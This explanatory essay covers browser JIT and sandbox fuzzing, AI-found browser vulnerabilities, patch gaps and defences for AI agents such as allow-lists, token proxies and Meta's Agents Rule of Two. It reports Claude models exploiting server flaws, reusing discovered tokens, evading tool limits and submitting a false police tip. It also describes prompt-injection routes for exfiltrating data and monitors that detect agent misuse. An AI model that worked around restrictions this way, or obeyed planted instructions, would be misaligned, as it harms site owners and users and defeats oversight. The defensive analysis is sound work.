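Changing code in the intermediate language wastes less effort than editing JavaScript syntax. A JavaScript function can return b + 42 directly, or it can store 42 in one variable and the sum in another, then return the sum. The compiler does the same work either way. A fuzzer that edits syntax may spend its time turning one version into the other, whereas a change in the intermediate language usually changes the calculation itself.

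To keep most of its programs working, Fuzzilli requires every variable to exist before another line uses it and every loop to be closed. It also keeps rough track of types to avoid obvious mistakes, and it undoes any mutation that makes a program fail. Between 50% and 75% of its programs ran without an error.

Fuzzilli uses code coverage to select which programs to keep. The testers build the engine with extra instructions that record which branches of its code have run. If a program reaches a new branch, Fuzzilli cuts it down to the smallest version that still reaches that branch and saves that version for further mutation. Fuzzilli can therefore start from a single line of JavaScript and gradually build programs that exercise the compiler.

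Groß and colleagues ran Fuzzilli over six months, in sessions of about a week on roughly 500 processor cores. To save time, they set the engines to compile a function after it had run about 100 times. Fuzzilli found 17 security vulnerabilities: eight in JavaScriptCore, five in SpiderMonkey and four in V8. Three were more than three years old.

### Wrong answers that do not crash

A fuzzer needs an oracle, a signal that something has gone wrong. The usual oracle is a crash, but a compiler bug may only produce a wrong number. Suppose the compiler calculates that an array index is at most 9 when it can be 10. A script that prints the index will run normally, but an attacker may be able to use the same error to make the compiler remove a bounds check that the program needs.

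*Jit-Picking* (2022), by Bernhard, Scharnowski and colleagues, describes a fuzzer that runs a script in the engine's interpreter and again with the JIT compiler, and reports a bug if the results differ. Differential fuzzing, as this is called, requires no description of the right answer, because two parts of the same engine should agree on it. Testers must exclude anything that may properly differ between runs, such as the time of day. Bernhard and colleagues found 32 bugs that were not publicly known, and Mozilla paid them a $10,000 bounty.

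*FuzzJIT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended Fuzzilli with a similar comparison. In one month the tool found 10 new bugs in JavaScriptCore, 5 in V8, 2 in SpiderMonkey and 16 in ChakraCore, the open-source version of Chakra. These totals include ordinary errors as well as security flaws, so they don't show that FuzzJIT is better than Fuzzilli at finding vulnerabilities.

A wrong value can also disappear before the script finishes, for example if the script multiplies it by zero. *DUMPLING* therefore compares the engine's state while the script is running. It records the variables at chosen points in the optimised code, using part of V8's mechanism for returning from compiled code to the interpreter. It then looks for a matching state in the interpreter's run. If there is none, one of the two runs is wrong.

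### Simulating an attacker inside the V8 sandbox

Ordinary fuzzing is a poor test of the V8 sandbox because the sandbox matters only after an attacker has corrupted the engine's heap. V8's developers therefore built special test versions of the engine that let testers corrupt the heap directly. Tests that relied on a real V8 bug to do this would stop working as soon as someone fixed the bug.

Testing the V8 sandbox starts from the assumption that an attacker can read and write anything inside it. Test builds of V8 give scripts this ability through the memory corruption API, a set of functions that can overwrite any byte in the sandbox. A tester can then corrupt an object with one line of code and see how the rest of V8 behaves.

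The last part is a detector. When the program crashes in V8's sandbox testing mode, a handler checks whether the crash indicates a violation of the sandbox's guarantees. Many crashes do not. For instance, if a corrupted size leads to an access in the empty memory beyond the region, the crash means that the sandbox has worked. An attempt to write to trusted memory, however, is a violation.

These tools let an outsider prove that a bypass works without also having a V8 exploit. Starting with Chrome 123, Google paid bounties for bypasses while the sandbox still had known problems, partly to learn what kinds of mistakes it contained.

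### Corrupting data as trusted code reads it

The memory corruption API lets a fuzzer change any byte, but most bytes have no effect on trusted code at that moment. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard, 2025) presents SbxBrk, a tool that instead targets the values V8's code is about to use. It intercepts the code just before each read from the sandbox and may change the value first.

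SbxBrk XORs the stored value with a mask, the same operation that constant blinding uses, and writes the result back to memory. A mask of zeros leaves the value unchanged. Most other masks change only a few bits, because a slightly wrong value is more likely to pass V8's checks than a very wrong one. The scripts come from Fuzzilli and stay the same. SbxBrk mutates only the list of masks, and it keeps a list if that list makes V8 execute code it hadn't executed before.

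For comparison, the researchers added the memory corruption API to Fuzzilli. They ran each fuzzer ten times for three days, with 384 processes and the same starting scripts. SbxBrk found six sandbox bugs, and the adapted Fuzzilli found one of them. Bars and colleagues concede that their version of Fuzzilli was not sophisticated, so the result mainly shows that a simple adaptation misses many sandbox bugs.

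SbxBrk found no security bugs without coverage guidance. It also found none when the researchers let it inject faults while V8 was starting up. V8 reads from the sandbox 193,639 times before reaching the first line of a script, and an early fault usually ended the test before the script ran.

SbxBrk found 19 security bugs, including those from a longer campaign. Google has fixed 17 and marked the other two as duplicates. Several are double fetches, in which trusted code reads a value twice and assumes that it hasn't changed. One was in V8's function for sorting arrays of numbers. The function read the array's length and then, if the memory was shared between threads, read the size again to decide how large a copy to make. If an attacker's second thread reduced the size between the two reads, V8 would sort the original number of elements in a copy too small to hold them, writing past its end.

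Another bug appeared only in a version of V8 compiled without optimisation. The code stores an index in the sandbox and uses it soon after. An optimised build would probably keep the index in a processor register, where an attacker can't change it, but the unoptimised build reads it back from the sandbox. Bars and colleagues compiled V8 with two versions of the same C++ compiler, released about six months apart, and counted the memory reads that each line of source code produced. The count differed for about 7,400 lines, or 2.84% of those that read memory. A compiler update can therefore introduce a sandbox vulnerability even if nobody edits V8.

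The researchers also had to switch off their oracle's checks for reads. The oracle, AddressSanitizer, adds memory checks to a program and normally stops it at the first invalid access. Google doesn't count reading outside the sandbox as a violation, but an invalid read sometimes came just before an invalid write, so stopping at the read would have hidden the violation.

### What AI models found in Firefox

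Fuzzers can try huge numbers of variations but are bad at working out why a piece of code might be wrong. Mozilla had tried using language models to read its code for bugs, but models such as GPT-4 produced too many false alarms. Results improved when agents could also write and run tests.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an early success by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 reported its first memory bug in SpiderMonkey after 20 minutes. While the researchers checked and reported it, the model produced 50 more crashing inputs. In two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025.

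Mozilla then used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026), Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities the model had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains the process. Mozilla ran many agents at once on temporary virtual machines and gave each a file to examine. An agent had to produce a test that demonstrated the bug. Other software then removed duplicates and passed the findings to engineers. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

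Firefox received 423 security fixes that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders had reported 41 of the bugs, and Mozilla had found another 111 internally, in addition to the 271. About a third of the 111, or roughly 37, came from fuzzing and other older techniques, so those techniques were still finding many bugs.

Some of the AI-found bugs had survived years of testing. One caused SpiderMonkey's JIT compiler to wrongly remove the step that fills in a new WebAssembly object. Mozilla and outside researchers had fuzzed that code extensively. Another bug was 20 years old, and a third appeared only when a table had more than 65,535 rows and a cell with an unusual setting.

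The agents also looked for ways to escape the renderer process, which fuzzers rarely find. Mozilla let them assume an attacker had already taken over the process. They could even change Firefox's source code, as long as the changed code ran only inside that process. V8's memory corruption API applies the same idea to a different boundary. The logs contained many attempts to escape by a method researchers had used before, all of which failed because Mozilla had since changed Firefox's design to block that whole class of attack.

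Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It based these ratings on the type of memory error, without building exploits, and assumes that any such error might be exploitable with enough work. Mozilla also says that a single high-severity bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox.

### Chrome's rising numbers

Chrome is also fixing more security bugs. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072, more than the previous 23 stable releases combined. Google attributes the increase to better detection and says Chrome has not become less secure.

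The next version, Chrome 151, brought another 370 security fixes in a single July release. In the release notes, Google credits itself with finding all seven critical bugs and 67 of the 71 rated high. It doesn't say there how many of these involved AI, but it credits one V8 bug to an outside researcher working with OpenAI's Codex Security. Only three of the 78 critical and high-rated bugs were in V8, and many of the rest were in graphics code.

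Mozilla argues from its own experience that a browser has a finite number of defects and that defenders can now hope to find them all. In the past an attacker could spend months looking for one bug that the defenders' tools had missed, and cheap, thorough searching removes that advantage.

This may be right for old code, but browsers add new code all the time. Mozilla itself warns that software could become too complicated for people to understand if AI writes more of it. Attackers can use similar models, and they need only one bug that the defenders haven't found. The large bug counts are good evidence that the models find real bugs, but they don't measure how many remain.

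### The interval between a fix and its installation

Firefox and Chrome are largely open source, so a fix usually becomes public before most users have it. Attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. Engineers call the time between the public fix and its installation the patch gap. Google keeps its bug reports private until most users have updated, but this doesn't hide the changed code.

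The gap between a public fix and the release containing it mattered less when an expert needed several weeks to turn a fix into an attack. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI has shortened that time by giving Anthropic's models the public fixes for 18 flaws in SpiderMonkey. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight of them, the first in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two. The median gap between fix and release was 19 days.

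These exploits worked against standalone SpiderMonkey, so an attacker would have needed further bugs to escape Firefox's renderer process. Even so, the most time-consuming part of the work now takes hours, while browser vendors still take days to deliver a fix.

Browser makers have responded with more frequent releases:

- Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one.
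- Chrome has had weekly security updates since 2023, as Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*, explain. By July 2026 Google was trying out two a week.
- From Chrome 153, in September 2026, full releases come every two weeks instead of every four. Google's *Fresher features, faster fixes* gives the patch gap as one of the reasons.

If fixes are equally likely to be ready on any day, they wait on average half the interval between releases. That is three and a half days with weekly updates and less than two with twice-weekly ones, not counting testing. Browsers then download the update automatically, but it takes effect only after a restart, which some people put off for days. Faster releases therefore shorten the time users are exposed but don't eliminate it, so the sandbox has to limit the damage in the meantime.

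The gap is much longer for products that borrow a browser's engine and update it late, like the Samsung browser that OtterSec attacked.

### Paying for bug reports

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws privately. The rewards in the Chrome 151 notes range from $500 to $36,000, and the V8 bug found with Codex Security earned $1,000. A bounty depends on someone at the company reading each report, and AI has made reports much easier to write than to check. Mozilla says that until early 2026, AI-written reports to open-source projects were mostly plausible but wrong.

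Browser teams have responded by asking for proof. Firefox's engineers told Ben Asher and colleagues that they trusted reports with a minimal test, a detailed demonstration and a suggested fix. Chrome's security team has clarified which submissions it accepts, and Bawa reports that it has published a guidance file for researchers to give to their AI agents. The team is also expanding its capacity to sort reports, which is now probably a bigger bottleneck than finding the bugs.

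### How quickly agent tools get fixes

There seems to be no public measurement of patch speed for agent tools to compare with Firefox's 19 days. Individual cases vary a good deal. When the July 2026 sandbox escapes became public, Cursor and OpenAI had already fixed flaws, but Google had not.

Cloud providers can apply fixes sooner than browser vendors because they update their own servers without waiting for users to restart anything, as Cloudflare does with V8's fixes. A local coding agent is harder to keep current because it may depend on the agent program, several plug-ins, a container image and the operating system's sandbox, all from different suppliers. Developers often pin a container image to one version so that their builds give the same result every time, and the image then gets no security updates until someone changes the version.

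Developers can't fix a model's weakness to prompt injection by correcting a faulty line of code. They can train the model further or add a filter, but the change may affect other behaviour, and similar injections may still work. The scaffold around the model is ordinary software, so its developers can fix its bugs as fast as browser developers fix theirs.

### Testing an agent's sandbox with a hostile agent

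Applying these methods to agents is an inference, though a fairly direct one for the sandbox. Like V8's testers, who don't wait for a real exploit, an agent's testers needn't wait for a successful injection. They can replace the model with a program that tries everything the sandbox should forbid, such as writing outside the project folder, reading the developer's keys or connecting to an outside server. ceLLMate's developers tested their filter for browser agents this way. Such a test gives the same result each time and costs very little, because it doesn't call a model.

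Detecting violations is simple too. A tester can put marked files outside the permitted folder and run a server that should never receive a connection. Any change to the files or request to the server is a violation, whatever the reason.

Fault injection would suit the scaffold, which runs outside the sandbox but reads data from inside it. A tester could alter each file name, file size and command result just before the scaffold reads it. To look for double fetches, the tester could replace a script after the user approves it but before the scaffold runs it. Bars and colleagues suggest applying their method to Firefox's sandbox for third-party libraries, and a scaffold has the same kind of boundary with far less code behind it.

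### An oracle for an agent's choices

Testing whether an agent uses its access well is much harder, because a harmful but permitted action doesn't cause a crash and there is no single correct program to compare with the agent's.

Testers can get round this by inventing the task themselves, so that they know beforehand which actions would be wrong. They can then plant something recognisable or record what the agent changes:

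| What the tester prepares | What counts as a failure | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random fake key in a file that the task does not need | The key appears in an outgoing message | A key that the agent has encoded or paraphrased |
| A copy of the files and databases from before the task | A change that the task did not call for | Leaks, which change nothing |
| The same task with and without a planted instruction | An action that is much more common with the instruction | Mistakes that the agent makes either way |

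Xiao and colleagues built a grader that used a planted secret as reliable evidence that an exploit worked. The grader put a random value in a file that a script in SpiderMonkey could not normally read, and counted an exploit as successful only if it obtained that value. The exploit also had to fail on the fixed version of the engine, which ruled out success by an unrelated route. In a second set of tests, on Windows, the grader rebuilt each submitted program, ran it on a fresh virtual machine, and checked the user's privileges before and after. It included a new random value each time so that the program could not just print the expected answer. A language model then looked for other forms of cheating.

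Those tests measured whether a model could carry out an attack on request, not whether it would misuse its access during ordinary work. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, the study of leaks between imitation websites, tested for such misuse. Its oracle checks for an exact match with the data the attacker asked for, so it gives few false alarms. But it would miss a leak if the agent rounded a bank balance or paraphrased the description of an illness, so the true rate of leaks may be higher than the reported one.

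Exact matching also cannot detect harm that involves no leak. Testers can detect some of this harm by having an imitation shop record orders. If the task was to compare two laptops and the record shows a purchase, the agent has failed, however reasonable its explanation. A few lines of code can check this. A language model can judge less clear-cut cases, though it may make mistakes.

The third test in the table adapts the comparison between interpreter and compiler. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so one pair of runs proves little. If an agent opens the key file in 2 of 100 normal runs but in 40 of 100 runs with a planted instruction, the instruction almost certainly caused the difference, even though the operating system permitted every read.

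Results of this kind are also weaker evidence than a browser's test results. When Mozilla fixes a bug, it can keep the script that triggered it as a permanent test, which the engine either passes or fails. If an agent leaks nothing in 300 independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true leak rate is below about 1%, since a rate of 1% would give 300 clean runs about 5% of the time. That limit applies only to the instructions tested, and an attacker can write different ones.

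## Harm done with access the sandbox allows

When an agent leaks a key it had permission to read, its sandbox may have worked as intended. Browser engineers built JIT hardening to stop a script from gaining abilities the browser never gave it. The hardening doesn't address how a script uses the abilities it already has.

That works for browsers because a web page starts with very little authority, meaning permission to act on the user's files, accounts and devices. A page needs the user's permission to use the camera, and it can read a file only if the user picks that file. An attacker who wants more access usually needs a memory corruption bug. An agent starts with far more authority, because a user who wants it to repair a program or pay a bill must first give it files, passwords and network access. An attacker who can influence the agent may be able to misuse that access without exploiting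 a bug.

Memory safety doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because a script written in Rust can delete a database as reliably as one written in C. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI similarly says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised there.

### A perfect container and a valid token

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer database, which another firm hosts online. The agent writes a script that runs in a flawless container, so the script can't read the host machine's files or interfere with its other programs. But it can reach the internet, and it has a token, a string of characters that the database accepts as proof of permission to read, change and delete records.

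The agent reads some sample records, then has the script download the rest, pick out the duplicates and send a delete request for each. One customer may have typed an instruction into the address field telling any AI system that reads it to send the whole customer list to an outside server. If the agent complies, its script makes one extra connection, which the container permits. The job can also go wrong without an attacker. If the agent decides that two customers with the same telephone number must be duplicates, the script will delete one customer's record for every couple that shares a landline.

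Destroying the container afterwards doesn't repair the damage, which is outside the container. A microVM would have forwarded the same requests. The database can't detect the problem either, because every request carries a valid token.

### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases that involved no attacker. Claude models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms, and reached data that a site had restricted with a token or a fee. They also used URL shorteners, which replace a long web address with a short one, to get around limits in Claude's page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

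Junghwan Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), describes several of these cases in more detail. In one, Claude Mythos Preview needed a public analysis tool on a university's server. The tool returned an error, so the model exploited a flaw in the server's software and ran the calculation there anyway. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the configuration file of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly.

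The case that made the news involved no flaw or token. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it said in a form on a Philadelphia police website that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic almost twelve weeks later. Any visitor may use that form, so there would have been no reason for a sandbox that allowed web browsing to block the submission.

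Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given. Training may contribute, because a model rewarded for exploiting a loophole can learn to look for loopholes elsewhere.

After a validator rejects its code, an AI agent may look for another way to run it, which a JIT compiler doesn't do. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that two recent Claude models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test sandbox in about 3% of scenarios, while the earlier Mythos 5 did so in 39%.

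Anthropic judged that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact". It considers them much less severe than the incidents it disclosed in July, when a partner's configuration mistake left Claude connected to the internet during cybersecurity tests and Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. This self-assessment seems fair for the cases described, but a spam label, rather than any control on Anthropic's side, kept the false tip from the police. The cases are also a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use, because Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, so even rare behaviour turns up.

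Anthropic responded by suspending live web access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The suspension makes it harder for Anthropic to compare its results with other companies', because AI companies normally run public tests of web search on the live internet. Anthropic also thinks that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. That is probably true of evaluations, where somebody writes the task carefully in advance, but users give agents vague tasks every day.

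### Limiting where code can connect

The simplest network control is to provide no network access. A script that sorts a spreadsheet doesn't need it, and without it the script can't send the contents anywhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes this as the default for its cybersecurity evaluations. The test environment can reach only the model's API, and the API keys are kept outside the environment. Anthropic found that models had made use of various mistakes in how staff had configured its sandboxes, though none of this compromised an outside system. With no access as the default, a forgotten setting leaves the connection closed.

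The company with the duplicate customers could work this way too. It could copy the records into the container, let the script produce a list of proposed deletions, and have an ordinary program apply the list after someone has checked it. The design is good, but someone has to build it for each kind of job.

Many jobs need some network access. For these, the operator can write an allow-list, which names the permitted destinations and blocks all others. If the list contains only the database, the script can't send the customer records to an attacker's server. A list of forbidden destinations would be nearly useless, because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes.

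An attacker may still be able to steal data through a service on the allow-list. If the list includes a file-sharing site, the attacker may have an account there, and the planted instruction can supply the login details. The script would then upload the customer list to a site the operator had approved. The lookup that turns a site's name into a numerical address can also carry data out, so a sandbox has to restrict lookups as well.

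Reading a page can also leak data, because the request for the page contains its address. Willison (2025) describes a common attack in which a planted instruction tells the model to add private data to the end of a web address and then visit it, so that the site's owner can read the data in the server's log. Claude's fetch tool can block this by refusing addresses that the model has composed itself, and an allow-list of domains gives stronger protection. Limits on addresses are easy to get slightly wrong, and Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap in the ones Anthropic uses for Claude's chat product. URL shorteners send the request on to a different address from the one the tool checked, so the tool has to check again after every redirect.

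### Keeping the token out of the script

An operator can also let a script use a token without ever seeing it. Deno's microVMs and Cloudflare's isolates both work roughly like this. With a proxy, a program that passes requests between the sandbox and the internet, the steps are:

1. The scaffold gives the script a meaningless placeholder in place of the token.
2. The script sends its request to the proxy, which is the only destination it can reach.
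3. The proxy checks the destination, and ideally the requested action, against the operator's rules.
4. If the request is acceptable, the proxy swaps the placeholder for the real token and forwards the request to the database.

The proxy has to tie each token to one destination. Otherwise the script could address a request to the attacker's server, and the proxy would attach the token. The proxy also has to read the requests. If it sees only the destination's name, it can't tell whether a request reads a record or deletes it. Most requests are encrypted, so operators usually make the sandbox trust a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt them.

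The proxy stops the script from stealing the token but not from misusing it, so the script that mistakes couples for duplicates can still delete their records. The operator therefore also needs to limit what each token allows, for example by issuing one that can only read and another that can delete at most 50 records.

A new container for each task clears away leftover files and passwords, and a token that expires after 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it the next day. But time limits do little against a fast script, which at 100 requests a second can delete 90,000 records before the token expires. A cap on the number of deletions is much better. Keeping deleted records recoverable for a month is better still, because it also covers mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for.

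| Defence | Customer list sent to an attacker | Wrong records deleted | Token stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network, with a copy of the records | Prevented | Prevented until someone applies the changes | No token to steal |
| Allow-list containing only the database | Prevented | No effect | Harder to send out |
| Proxy that holds the token | No effect without an allow-list | No effect without a limit on deletions | Prevented |
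| New container for each task | No effect | No effect | Removes leftover copies |
| Token that expires in 15 minutes | Little effect | Little effect | Limits later use |
| Cap of 50 deletions | No effect | At most 50 lost | Limits the damage |

Monitoring can fill some of the gaps if it acts quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's new tools should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. By then the script could have deleted 180,000 records. Anthropic's system blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That is fast enough, but the system checks for attempts to escape or probe the test environment, so an ordinary request to delete a customer would probably not be blocked.

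### Chromium's Rule of 2 and Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has a "Rule of 2" for its own programmers. A piece of code may have at most two of these properties:

- It handles untrustworthy input.
- Its language doesn't guarantee memory safety, as with C++.
- It runs with high privilege, outside a sandbox.

An image decoder reads files from strangers, so it already has the first property. Its developers have to run it in a sandbox if they write it in C++, and they need a memory-safe language such as Rust if it has to run with high privilege.

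Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts this to agents. Meta also credits Willison's "lethal trifecta", the dangerous combination of private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

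"Changing state" covers any lasting change, such as deleting a record or buying a ticket. If a task needs all three properties and can't continue in a new session with an empty context, Meta's rule requires a person to approve the agent's actions or the developer to provide another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

Meta's main example is an agent that manages email. A spam message contains instructions to collect the private contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer can remove untrusted input (A) by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, or remove access to private data (B) by running it in a test environment with no real mail. To restrict what the agent sends (C), the developer can allow replies only to trusted recipients or require the user to check each draft.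 The database agent also has all three properties, since customers typed some of the text it reads, so it needs supervision under Meta's rule.

Meta's rule resembles Chromium's, but Meta had no equivalent of a memory-safe language to offer. (This comparison is an inference; Meta mentions Chromium's policy only as inspiration.) A Chromium programmer can rewrite a decoder in Rust and then run it outside the sandbox, but agent developers have no way to make a model always ignore planted instructions. Chromium's rule would therefore treat every agent that reads strangers' text like a C++ program handling untrusted input, and the agent would have to give up high privilege entirely. Meta instead divides privilege into B and C and lets the agent keep one. This is considerably more permissive, and most useful agents would be impossible without it.

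### Objections to the agents' rule

An agent that followed the rule could still have sent the false police tip. Claude Haiku 4.5 was reading arbitrary web pages (A) and could submit forms (C), and it needed no private data to send the tip. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements the older principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs.

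Mistakes matter most for agents with B and C. Meta gives the example of an internal coding agent that can change production systems with minimal human intervention because it reads only material from trusted authors. Such an agent could still delete the wrong table after misreading an honest request. Filtering by author can also let in untrusted text, for example when an employee pastes a customer's complaint into an internal document.

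Malicious instructions can also persist between sessions. Suppose an agent without access to private data reads a malicious page and saves some notes, then opens them the next day in a session that can use the company's mail. The context is new, but the notes contain the planted instruction and appear to be the agent's own. Files in a project folder can carry instructions forward in the same way. To prevent this, the scaffold would have to record where each note came from and treat it as untrusted input in later sessions.

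Meta allows an agent to change its combination of properties partway through. It can start on the open internet without private data, then lose its outside connection when it gets access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because text from the internet is still in the agent's context. For the same reason, the agent should not be able to modify those internal systems freely, or a planted instruction could make it delete things there.

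Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, calls the rule a good starting point but objects that it restricts what agents can do and, where it relies on human approval, "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". It recommends that developers also map each agent's workflow and work out in advance how someone might attack it. The security blog mbgsec (2025) was more enthusiastic and welcomed the move towards "hard boundaries" after AI companies had suggested that they could fix prompt injection. Both reactions are reasonable, because a rule that a developer can check against a list of tools is much easier to enforce than an instruction to be careful, but the difficult cases all end in a request for somebody's approval.

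### Asking the user for permission

Evoke Security claims that approval fails but offers no measurements. The research on ignored warnings that Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite is consistent with that claim. Meta acknowledges that a design that follows its rule can fail, for example through a user "blindly confirming" a warning.

At SPIDES's average of 1.84 approvals per task, someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would see about 37 requests a day. If one request in a thousand is harmful (an invented figure), that person would meet one roughly every 27 working days, after approving about a thousand harmless ones. Few people would still be reading carefully by then, and a lower rate of harmful requests would make the problem worse.

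Browser permission prompts have several advantages that agents' prompts lack. A browser prompt names one website and one ability from a short, fixed list, such as using the microphone. The browser writes the question, and the page can't alter it or click the button. An agent may ask to run a 40-line script whose effect the user can't judge at a glance. If the agent also writes the explanation, an attacker who controls the agent can decide what the user reads. The scaffold should therefore fill in the important details of the prompt, such as the recipient of a message or the number of records to delete, from the request itself.

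Refusing a permission request is also more disruptive with an agent than with a browser. A person who denies a news site permission to send notifications can still read the news, but refusing an agent's command may stop the job the person asked for. A browser can also remember the person's answer for each site, but remembering that an agent may run Python in effect approves every Python script the agent later writes.

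Even with these advantages, so many websites asked to send notifications, and so many people refused or ignored the requests, that around 2020 Firefox and Chrome began to make many of them less prominent. Agents can prompt people less often by running harmless commands in a sandbox without asking, and asking only before actions that reach outside it. Meta is also researching oversight agents that could approve some actions in a person's place. An oversight agent that reads the same planted text could be misled by it too, so it would be safer to show it only the user's request and the proposed action. Chrome takes a similar precaution with the gating function for Agent Origin Sets.

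The file picker may be a better model than the permission prompt. When a website needs a photograph, the browser opens a window in which the user chooses one, and the site receives only that file. The user grants access by doing something they wanted to do anyway, so there is no yes-or-no question to answer carelessly. An agent's scaffold could likewise give the agent access to only the three invoices that the user attached and let it write only to the recipient the user selected. For the customer database, the agent could list the duplicates and an employee could tick the ones to remove. With 5,000 duplicates, though, the employee will probably want to tick them all at once without checking each one.
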